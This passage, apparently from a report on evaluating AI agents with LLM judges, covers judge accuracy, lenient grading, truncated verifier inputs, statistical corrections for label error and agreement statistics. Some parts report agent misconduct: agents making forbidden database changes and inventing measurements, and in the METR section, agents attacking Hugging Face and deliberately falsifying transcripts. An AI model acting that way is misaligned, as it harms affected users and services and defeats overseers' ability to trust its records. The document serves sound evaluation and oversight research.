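Their second experiment provides stronger evidence that the model can use this information. They looked for attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier text it draws on, that tended to focus on the labelled step. On new runs, the researchers used these heads to pick a step by vote, then altered the model's calculations to favour it. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs from 14.3% to 30.2%, but on long runs it named the agent less accurately than with the best prompt. The method still needs labelled failures to select the heads. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a closed model over the internet can't apply it.

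### Judging one operation at a time

A judge can also examine each operation separately instead of searching the whole trace. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Deepchecks, which develops evaluation software. Logging tools divide a trace into spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. The judge rates every model call on how well the output followed its instructions and how sound the reasoning was, and every tool call on whether it did what it was meant to do. Separate checks cover the agent's behavior as a whole, including whether it wasted calls or strayed from its plan.

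One run shows why both types of check are useful. An agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. The span checks caught the invented numbers and a badly formed tool call, but missed the poor search and the repeated, useless calls because no single operation revealed either problem. The checks on the whole agent caught the invented numbers, the poor search and the repeated calls, but missed the badly formed call.

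Madvil and colleagues tested the system on TRAIL, a set of 148 traces in which people labelled 841 errors. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 82.3% of the spans it flagged in web-research traces had a labelled error, as did 86.0% in software traces. When the same model read each trace in one go, the figures were 29.2% and 7.0%, and 6% of the web-research traces and 23% of the software traces were too long for it to read.

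These percentages can't be compared with the step accuracies on Who&When because they measure the share of flagged spans that had a labelled error. A judge that flags one span correctly and misses five others scores 100%. The traces average almost six labelled errors each, and the system doesn't have to decide which one made the run fail, so its list of errors is a useful starting point for a diagnosis but not a complete one.

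TRAIL's labels are also inconsistent. In one trace, a model repeatedly called a scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators put the error on the tool call at two steps and on the model call at the next two, although the cause was the same each time. A developer who counted these labels would blame the tool for half of these errors.

### A judge that almost always passes the run

Im tested automated grading on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each agent tried each task three times under each of four safety set-ups, for a total of 2,160 runs. The judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, read the customer's instructions and the conversation, including tool calls, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The benchmark's own grader compared the final database and the agent's actions with the reference.

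The judge graded every run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passed | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Benchmark failed | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The judge passed 96% of all runs, including 92% of those the benchmark failed. It agreed with the benchmark on 56.2% of runs, slightly more than the 53.4% that a program would get by passing every run without reading it. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is (0.562 − 0.531) ÷ (1 − 0.531) = 0.07.

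The program that passes everything would also agree with itself 100% of the time, so repeatability doesn't show that a judge is correct. Asking the same judge again can remove some random variation, but not an error it makes every time.

The benchmark can be wrong too, as the audits of its airline tasks showed. Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 of the runs by hand, working separately and without seeing any grader's verdict, and then settled their disagreements. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im adjusted the results for how the sample was chosen. On whether the agent handled the request correctly, the benchmark agreed with the human labels in 81.8% of runs, and the judge agreed with them in 58.4%. The judge wrongly passed an estimated 39.9%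 of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%.

### Eleven forbidden changes

In 11 of the 120 labelled runs, the agent changed the database in a way the policy forbade. For example, one agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's rules. The judge passed all 11 runs, and still passed all 11 when Im added the policy to its input.

The judge's input had left out parts of long tool results and conversations, so Im repeated the test with complete transcripts. The judge passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it. Im also tried two stronger judges and a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred.

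| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark | 0 | 40 | 9 |

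The rule's perfect score on the 11 runs is less impressive than it looks. Im counted a run as a forbidden change only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for. The rule checks exactly this, so it couldn't have missed one. The rule also uses the benchmark's specification of whether each task calls for a change, which the judges don't have.

The middle column is a better test because it covers every run in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught fewer than half of these. In most of the runs it missed, the agent needed to make a change and did, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the rule would pass a run in which the refund agent paid $41.20 instead of $412.

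Eleven cases are also too few for a precise estimate. In a random sample, passing 10 of 11 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 59% to almost 100%, and this sample wasn't random, because Im chose the 120 runs partly by how the graders had disagreed. The 929 runs that the judge passed and the benchmark failed are better evidence that this judge is too lenient, but they don't show how often it misses forbidden changes.

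GPT-5.6 Sol was a much better judge than the older models. It caught more wrong decisions than the simple rule, but it wrongly marked 11 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures. With the policy added, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but wrongly failed 40 of the 55 correct runs. The number of bad runs a judge catches means little without the number of good runs it rejects, since a judge that failed every run would catch all the bad ones.

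Some of those 40 rejections may reflect a different standard. The annotators counted a run as compliant if its final result followed the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. A judge that applied the policy to every step would have rejected such a run. A rule that calls every run compliant matched the human labels on policy compliance 68.8% of the time, and no grader did better. The annotators also found this question the hardest, and their kappa was only 0.31 even after they had met to clarify the criterion.

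### A verifier that never saw the evidence

Three of Im's four safety set-ups included a verifier, another model that checked each proposed database change. The verifier read only the latest 20 messages of the conversation, each cut to 800 characters. If these still totalled more than 6,000 characters, it read only the latest eight.

In one retail run, a customer asked for a valid change to a pending order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of the tool's reply, so the digest left it out. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because the conversation didn't confirm the status, and the harness then blocked the change and ended the run. In another run, the digest dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The verifier rejected valid cancellation and return requests until the agent gave up. The judge passed both runs, although neither customer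 got what they asked for.

The safety set-ups didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. The digest is a plausible reason, but Im traced the missing facts in only two runs and didn't repeat the experiment with a corrected digest. A developer can test for this problem as they would for context loss in an agent, by searching the verifier's exact input for each fact it needed.

Im found the same kind of fault in the program that prepared transcripts for the human annotators, and corrected it before they started. Without the fix, the annotators would also have worked from incomplete evidence.

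### Testing judges on planted errors

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, avoided some disputes about labels by planting known errors. They took runs by research agents, which search the web and write reports with sources, and had a language model insert one error into a single step or passage of each. Two people checked that the error was present in the altered version and absent from the original, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.86. The judge then scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score.

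The best judges succeeded in 45.7% of pairs with a reasoning error, 54.5% with a tool-use error and 47.5% with an error in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so these rates shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen3-32B scored zero on reasoning errors, presumably because it gave both items in nearly every pair the same score. The test included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not the newer models that did better in the other studies.

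Judges did better when they scored individual steps instead of whole runs. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. This supports Madvil and colleagues' finding with a different measure and different data. But judges were better at noticing that a report had drifted off topic when they could read all of it.

Planted errors of this kind differ from natural ones because the rest of the run stays the same. If someone changed "Flex fare" to "Basic fare" in a successful refund run, the agent would still pay the refund. A judge would see a contradiction, but not the wrongful refusal that normally follows such a mistake. This could make the error easier or harder to notice, so the success rates in *Time to REFLECT* don't directly predict how well judges will do on natural failures.

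Counsel (Pisupati and colleagues, 2026) also tests the judge's explanation. As Im describes it, people labelled the critiques that judges had written. This can expose a judge that correctly fails a run but gives the wrong reason, for example citing the agent's tone when the real problem was a missing refund. But a label on one judge's critique doesn't apply to another's, so each new judge needs new labels. Im's labels describe the runs, so anyone can use them to test another grader.

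### What to delegate

Judges are already useful for deciding what a person should read first. With GLM-5.2, DeFA's answer was within three steps of the label in 71.7% of Who&When runs. A single prompt with the whole log did nearly as well, at 68.5%, so a developer who only needs a place to start may not need DeFA. These figures overstate how well both methods locate errors in short runs, because an answer in the middle of a ten-step run is within three steps of most other steps.

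Automated judges can also help find patterns across many failures. On the Magentic-One runs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, despite their poor accuracy on individual runs. This works when a judge's errors are spread fairly evenly across agents. A judge that tends to blame one agent will produce a misleading total however many runs it reads, so a person should check a random sample.

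A judge can also suggest repairs, if something else tests them. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise written instructions for spreadsheet agents. On 100 new tasks, the agents scored 6 to 15 points higher than with instructions based on another automated analysis. If a bad diagnosis led to a revision that didn't raise the score, the developer could discard that revision.

A rule should decide anything that can be determined directly from the records. For the refund agent, a program can check whether a refund was due, whether one was made, and whether the amount and card were right. Someone first has to define when a refund is due for each type of ticket, but not for each customer. The rule's verdict should override the judge's unless the rule is wrong.

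People should decide whether the evaluation is sound and what an ambiguous policy means. They should also review a sample of the runs the judge passed, particularly those in which the agent spent money or deleted something, because a lenient judge will leave mistakes of this kind out of the list of failures. Before paying for an expensive repair, they should use a rerun to test whether the step the judge identified as the cause really led to the failure.

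Sometimes a judge gives no verdict. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after grading 7,653 of 8,750 software results. The paper bases its main analysis on the three other judges and reports Claude's results separately. Developers should record missing verdicts as missing, because counting them as failures would blame the agent for a fault in the judge.

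## Evaluating the judge when the reference is imperfect too

A judge's measured accuracy is how often it agrees with reference labels, the verdicts that researchers treat as correct. People wrote most of those labels, and even TraceElephant's experienced annotators often disagreed about the decisive step before they discussed it. To find out how often a judge is right, a developer needs verdicts that are known to be right. But checking the source of those verdicts, whether a person, a model or some other procedure, requires another set of verdicts, which would need checking too.

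Some researchers add a meta-judge, a language model that grades other judges' verdicts and explanations. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work. In one system, several models score each verdict and discard those below a threshold, which raised precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a test of judges. Another study found meta-judges about as biased as single judges. A meta-judge can catch a careless verdict, but it may also repeat the misreading that led to a wrong one. The survey lists shared biases among the unsolved problems.

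### Two precedents

In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. A good detector registers the waves if they are there, but physicists needed a good detector to find out whether they were there. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the "experimenter's regress" in *Changing Order* (1985), and argued that experiment and logic alone couldn't have ended the dispute.

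Weber's critics tried to calibrate the detectors with electrical pulses of known strength, and their signal processing picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin disputes Collins's account, partly because the critics also analysed their data by Weber's own method and still found nothing. Both methods were open to doubt, but a single flaw was less likely to explain both results.

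Hasok Chang describes a more encouraging case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms requires a series of known temperatures, and therefore a thermometer that already works. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by comparing thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This let him reject mercury as a standard without having a thermometer he trusted.

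The same test works on a judge. A developer can rename the agents, reword the question or rearrange the evidence, and reject a judge whose verdicts change. Passing is only weak evidence that a judge is accurate, since Im's customer-service judge was highly consistent and still often wrong.

Chang also describes how an imperfect standard can lead to a better one. People first judged heat by touch, used that sense to make crude thermometers, and eventually trusted thermometers enough to correct their sense of touch. Similarly, a developer can use rough labels to find a judge's obvious mistakes, then use the improved judge to find mistakes in the labels.

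### Whether reading is easier than acting

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using judges to read traces brings back the problems of agent evaluation, because the judge needs evaluating too, and so does whatever evaluates the judge. They reply that a model can be unreliable as an agent and still grade traces competently, because looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed amount of text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They add that a judge reads each trace only a few times, so this costs less than running more evaluations.

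The reply is convincing for narrow questions, such as whether the agent called the refund tool. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) provides some evidence from a different task. Caban classified 55 papers by how they measured agreement between raters, and had three language models classify them independently. The four raters agreed well on which statistic a paper had used (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834), because the answer is printed in the paper. They agreed much less on whether it was the right statistic (0.536).

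Diagnosis usually requires that harder kind of interpretation. Claiming that the misread fare caused a failure means claiming that the failure would not have happened without the misreading, and no passage in the trace shows this.

The judge's advantage over the agent also depends on why the agent failed. If the agent lost track of a request over a hundred steps, the judge has a simpler job because it can look for the request in one input. But if the agent misread the fare rule, the judge has to read the same rule, and may misread it in the same way if it is built on the same model.

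A judge that only reads is also limited to what the log contains. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decisive evidence may be elsewhere, for example in a database, and reviews judges that query the environment, run code or look up documents before deciding. Such a judge could check whether the customer's refund exists. But it is also an agent that chooses its actions over several steps, so it gives up some of the advantage that Kirgis and colleagues claim for reading.

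Their reply therefore supports using judges, but it doesn't end the regress, and they don't claim it does. They still recommend checking the judge's labels against human labels on traces that nobody used when developing the judge's instructions.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a developer knows how often a judge errs, they can correct the totals it reports. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 failed runs and blames the evaluation for 300 of them. Its sensitivity is 0.90, meaning it flags 90% of real evaluation faults, and its specificity is 0.85, meaning it leaves 85% of the other failures unflagged. The flagged share mixes correct and false accusations:

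flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, that gives (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 20%. The 1,000 failures divide as follows.

| | Evaluation at fault | Something else at fault | Total |
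|---|---|---|---|
| Judge blames the evaluation | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Judge blames something else | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 300 accusations, 120 (40%) are false, even though the judge is right about most runs of either kind. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which accusations are false.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a separate set of human-labelled runs. That validation set needn't contain the same share of evaluation faults as the 1,000 failures. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share between the two sets, the formula's average error stayed below 0.007, while a method that converts judge scores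 directly into estimates was off by as much as 0.14. A developer can therefore validate the judge on equal numbers of evaluation faults and other failures, which gives good estimates of both sensitivity and specificity even if evaluation faults are rare.

The formula works poorly with a weak judge, because the denominator is small and magnifies every error in the numerator. For GPT-5 in the τ-Bench Airline audit, the denominator would be 0.92 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.44. A one-point error in the flagged share would then shift the estimate by 2.3 points.

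Small validation samples can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In the 1,000-run example, the corrected rate would also be negative if the measured specificity fell below 0.70, because false accusations alone would then account for more than the 300 flags.

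*The RAT* (2026) concludes that large numbers of labels from judges with high false-positive rates can't replace even a modest number of human labels. The paper supplemented 200 human-labelled answers with up to 5,000 labels from such judges.

A judge's error rates can also change with the agent it evaluates. The formula lets a developer reuse error rates measured on an old agent for a new one, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this assumes the judge performs equally well on both. A more capable agent may make subtler mistakes, which the judge misses more often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows the error rates to differ between groups of outputs. For a diagnosis, the groups could be short and long runs, since judges were much less accurate on long ones.

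### When the human labels are wrong too

The example so far has assumed that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, but in practice the developer measures them against human labels. Suppose the validation set has 200 runs with evaluation faults and 200 failures with other causes, and the annotators label 10% of each group wrongly. The measured sensitivity and specificity depend on which runs the annotators mislabel.

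| Human labels | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.90 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 10% wrong, independently of the judge | 0.825 | 0.775 | 12.5% |
| 10% wrong, on runs the judge also gets wrong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 26% |

When the errors are independent, the annotators correctly label 180 of the 200 evaluation faults, and the judge flags 162 of those. The annotators also wrongly label 20 of the other failures as evaluation faults, and the judge flags three of those. The measured sensitivity is (162 + 3) ÷ (180 + 20) = 0.825. The judge looks worse than it is because it is marked wrong whenever it is right and the annotators are wrong.

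When the errors coincide, the judge misses the same 20 evaluation faults as the annotators. It also wrongly labels 30 of the other failures as evaluation faults, and the annotators make the same mistake in 20 of those. The judge now flags every run that the annotators labelled as an evaluation fault, so its measured sensitivity is 1.00. It agrees with the annotators on 390 of the 400 runs but is right about only 350.

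In both cases, the judge and the true causes are the same and the annotators are wrong equally often. Only the overlap between their errors differs, and this changes the estimate from 12.5% to 26%. A larger validation set wouldn't narrow that gap, because more labels reduce the effect of chance but don't correct the annotators' mistakes.

People often clean up labels by reviewing only the runs where the judge and the annotators disagree. This works well when their errors are independent, because the 80 disagreements then include 35 of the annotators' 40 errors. When the errors coincide, the judge and the annotators disagree on only ten runs, and the annotators are right about all ten. All 40 of the annotators' errors are then in runs where the judge agrees with them, so a reviewer has to sample those runs as well.

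Annotators who see a judge's verdict before giving their own may repeat its errors. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases labels towards the verdict. Hiding the verdict avoids this problem, but annotators and judge may still make the same errors if they read the same truncated transcript or ambiguous policy.

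If the annotators' own error rates are known, a developer can correct for those too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a method that works when the judge's errors are independent of the annotators'. In the independent case, the judge flags 165 runs that the annotators labelled as evaluation faults and 45 that they labelled otherwise. If x is the number of real faults it flags and y is the number of other failures it flags, then:

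0.9x + 0.1y = 165

0.1x + 0.9y = 45

The solution is x = 180 and y = 30, which recovers the true sensitivity of 0.90 and the false-accusation rate of 0.15. When all the errors coincide, the right-hand sides are 200 and 10. Solving the equations then gives about 224 flagged faults out of 200 real ones and −14 other flagged failures. These counts are impossible, so the developer can tell that the errors weren't independent. A smaller overlap can produce estimates that are believable but wrong. If 15 of the annotators' 40 errors fell on runs the judge also got wrong, instead of the five expected by chance, the method would give a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.91.

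Imperfect labels also make the results depend on the mix of runs in the validation set. If 20% of its runs had evaluation faults, as in the full set of failures, the same judge and the same independent human errors would give a sensitivity of 0.67, a specificity of 0.83 and a corrected share of 26%. On a representative sample like this, the formula corrects for the judge's errors but not for the annotators'. The annotators would also report 26% if they labelled all 1,000 runs themselves, because they would label 180 of the 200 evaluation faults and 80 of the other 800 failures as evaluation faults.

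### Choosing an agreement statistic

Published studies often summarise a judge's accuracy, or the quality of human labels, in one chance-corrected statistic, such as kappa or alpha. Caban found that 26 of his 55 papers reported none. He recommends choosing one according to how the raters worked:

| Raters and ratings | Statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two raters for every item, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
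| Three or more ratings for every item, always the same number, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more ratings on an ordered scale, or ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| The same two raters for every item, continuous scores | Intraclass correlation |

On an ordered scale, the two kappas count a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Alpha can give the larger gap more weight.

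None of these statistics can replace sensitivity and specificity, because each one also depends on how common evaluation faults are. The judge in the example, checked against correct labels, has a kappa of 0.75 if half the runs have evaluation faults, 0.63 if 20% do and 0.33 if 5% do. A developer who compared kappas from two datasets could mistake a difference in the data for a difference between judges.

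A judge can also agree well with humans overall but poorly on one kind of case. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if two records describe the same thing. The judges' agreement with human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.74 to 0.87. But when prompts exposed the records' labels, the correlation with human ratings was 0.78 to 0.87 for non-matching records and only 0.23 to 0.41 for matching ones.

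Agreement among people shows how far a label can serve as a reference. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of models' replies about mental health. Their alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than chance would predict. Adding more psychiatrists won't produce a reliable reference until someone defines more clearly what counts as safe. An ambiguous airline policy causes the same problem, and an annotator who finds two defensible readings shouldn't have to record either as the truth.

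Caban proposes minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. The first comes from Krippendorff and the other two are Caban's own. He warns that they could become a box-ticking exercise, and the example with wrong human labels shows how. The judge's true accuracy is the same throughout, but its kappa is 0.60 when the annotators' errors are independent, which is below the lowest threshold, and 0.95 when they coincide, which is well above the highest.

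### Checks that rely less on labels

A fixed program can settle some questions of fact without a judge, and it can also check a judge's quotations from the trace. Caban asked his three model raters to quote the sentence supporting each answer, then searched for it in the paper. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the text. The answers may still be right, but those quotations can't count as evidence for them.

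A fixed rule always grades the same answer the same way, but the rule can be wrong. Caban gives the example of a grader that checks answers to "What is the capital of France?" for the word "Paris", and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Anyone can find that fault by reading the rule, but they can't read the reasons for a language model's verdict in the same way.

A developer can plant faults to create failures whose causes are known in advance. They take a refund run that passed and change only the reference answer, the refund tool, or the summary that carries the request forward. If the run now fails, and passes again when the change is undone, the developer knows the cause without anyone reading the trace. Using the runs with tool and context faults, the developer can also measure how often the judge wrongly blames the evaluation. They can mix some of the planted runs into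 the annotators' work to measure how often people get the cause wrong, and use that rate to correct for their errors.

Weber's objection to the calibration pulses applies here too, because planted faults may not resemble natural ones. A judge may therefore find the planted faults and still miss natural ones, though a judge that misses obvious planted faults is unfit for use.

Another safeguard is to combine methods that fail in different ways. If a judge blames the reference answer, an engineer can correct that answer and regrade the run, and a person who hasn't seen the verdict can compare the reference answer with the policy. A long trace might confuse the judge, but regrading doesn't depend on reading the trace. All three methods could still be wrong if the policy document were out of date.

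A panel of judges is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is about these correlated errors. By the usual formula, a panel of n judges is worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges, where r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is 9 ÷ 4.52, or about two.

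Caban recommends drawing judges from at least two providers. A judge doesn't always favour models from its own provider, and a developer can test whether it does. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it assessed. The judge underestimated the rate it was measuring by 0.041 for that model and by 0.039 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

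### Estimating the truth from disagreement

Latent-class models are meant to work without trusted labels. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their method treats the true label as unknown and estimates it, along with each rater's error rates, from how the raters agree and disagree.

Three raters who each answer yes or no can produce eight combinations of answers. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of cases where the true answer is yes, and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Two raters give only three independent shares for five unknowns, so many different solutions fit equally well.

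The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another once the true cause is fixed. Suppose a developer breaks this assumption by using the judge from the example twice, getting identical verdicts on all 1,000 failures, and adding one annotator who is right 90% of the time. The only solution that fits is one in which both copies of the judge are perfect. The estimated share of evaluation faults is then 30% instead of 20%, and the estimated share of those faults that the annotator catches is 58% instead of 90%.

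With three raters, the estimates use all seven numbers, so none are left to test the assumption. More raters add data, but they help only if their errors have different sources. A rule, a rerun and a person would be a better set of raters than three language models. If some planted faults are available, the developer can also compare the model's estimated error rates with the rates measured on those faults.

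### Multiplying the losses

Faults in the tasks and the simulated users add to the judge's errors, and Caban proposes a model of how these losses combine:

overall validity ≤ task validity × simulation validity × judgment validity

If the tasks retain 70% of the valid signal, the simulated users 80% and the judge 75%, the evaluation as a whole retains 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, or 42%. Looking only at the judge's 75% would be too optimistic. This holds in general, but the 42% figure is much less certain.

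Caban describes the formula as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. It assumes that the three losses are independent. If each percentage is the share of tasks that a stage leaves sound, 42% of tasks survive all three stages under that assumption. If the losses all fall on different tasks, only 25% survive (100 − 30 − 20 − 25). If they overlap as much as possible, 70% survive, so the product is not an upper limit. Caban is more concerned about pipelines in which one company's models fill all three roles. He expects their true validity to fall below the product, because figures measured on other pipelines would leave out the biases the models share.

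The three quantities also measure different things. Task validity is based on the distance between two distributions, simulation validity is a correlation between results with simulated and real users, and judgment validity is an agreement statistic, so multiplying them doesn't give the percentage of correct scores.

Caban applied the model to five benchmark configurations and couldn't complete the calculation for any of them. Most of the benchmarks grade with a fixed rule, so there is no second rater to measure agreement with. In addition, the task figure for τ-bench's retail tasks comes from its airline tasks, where an agent passed 38% by doing nothing. The formula is a useful reminder to examine every stage, but it doesn't yet give developers a number they could use to adjust a score.

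Caban's survey of the 55 papers faces a similar regress, because he tested his classification with language models while arguing that researchers rely too readily on them. The raters agreed well on which papers lacked a chance-corrected statistic, so the models' results support his count of those papers. His main finding, that 80% of the papers misused, omitted or incompletely reported these statistics, has much weaker support. The four raters' estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, and their alpha of 0.536 on the underlying judgment is below his own minimum of 0.67. Caban reports all of this and advises treating the 80% as an expert estimate. A separate word search of the papers also exposed errors in two of his own classifications, which he corrected.

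### Agents that investigate agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case with too much material for people to read. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

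The researchers gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed agents of their own. These agents looked for patterns and selected short passages for the researchers to inspect. The researchers tried to check the work by hand, but the passages were hard to understand without their context and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so they had to rely on much of it unchecked. Kirgis and colleagues' comparison between reading and acting doesn't fit this case well, because the readers were agents working through far more text than a model can take in at once.

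METR states three limits on the analysis. The analysis agents may have made errors that nobody caught. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents' biases may have influenced the researchers' impressions, since GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents were deceptive. It noticed no specific lie, but about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model as the analysis agents.

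A second reading by the same model didn't remove the bias. One analysis agent had described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The researchers then had another agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first description might have been too harsh. A developer who relied on the second review would have ended up further from METR's view.

The researchers had better checks for narrower questions. To estimate how complete their records were, they took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the action that sent each one. They tested their reconstructed times against 20 exact timestamps. Agents had deliberately falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, so even the records weren't fully reliable.

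METR believes a person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But nobody could have read the material in six days, so the realistic alternative to using the agents was to leave most of it unread. METR therefore reports its findings with less confidence than it would have in a simpler case.

### When to stop checking

A developer can stop checking when the remaining doubt couldn't change the decision, even though no number of checks can prove that the last one was sound. Suppose a benchmark audit is worthwhile if evaluation faults cause more than 10% of failures. If the validation set is large enough to ignore chance, the estimates of 12.5%, 20% and 26% all support the audit, so it doesn't matter which is right. If the audit is worthwhile only above 15%, the lowest estimate no longer supports it, and the developer should find out whether the annotators share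 the judge's errors.

The purpose also determines which errors matter. For rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search that misses as few as possible, because a person can check each flagged case by hand. For a claim about what causes failures in general, both missed cases and false alarms distort the answer.

Whether to check each accusation depends mostly on how much time checking would save. In the 1,000-run example, 120 of the judge's 300 accusations against the evaluation are false. Suppose a person needs half an hour to compare a reference answer with the policy, and eight hours to undo a wrong change to a sound reference. Checking every accusation would take 150 hours, while acting on all of them unchecked would lead to 960 hours of repairs. If only one accusation in 20 were false, the repairs would take 120 hours, and checking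 every accusation would no longer save time.
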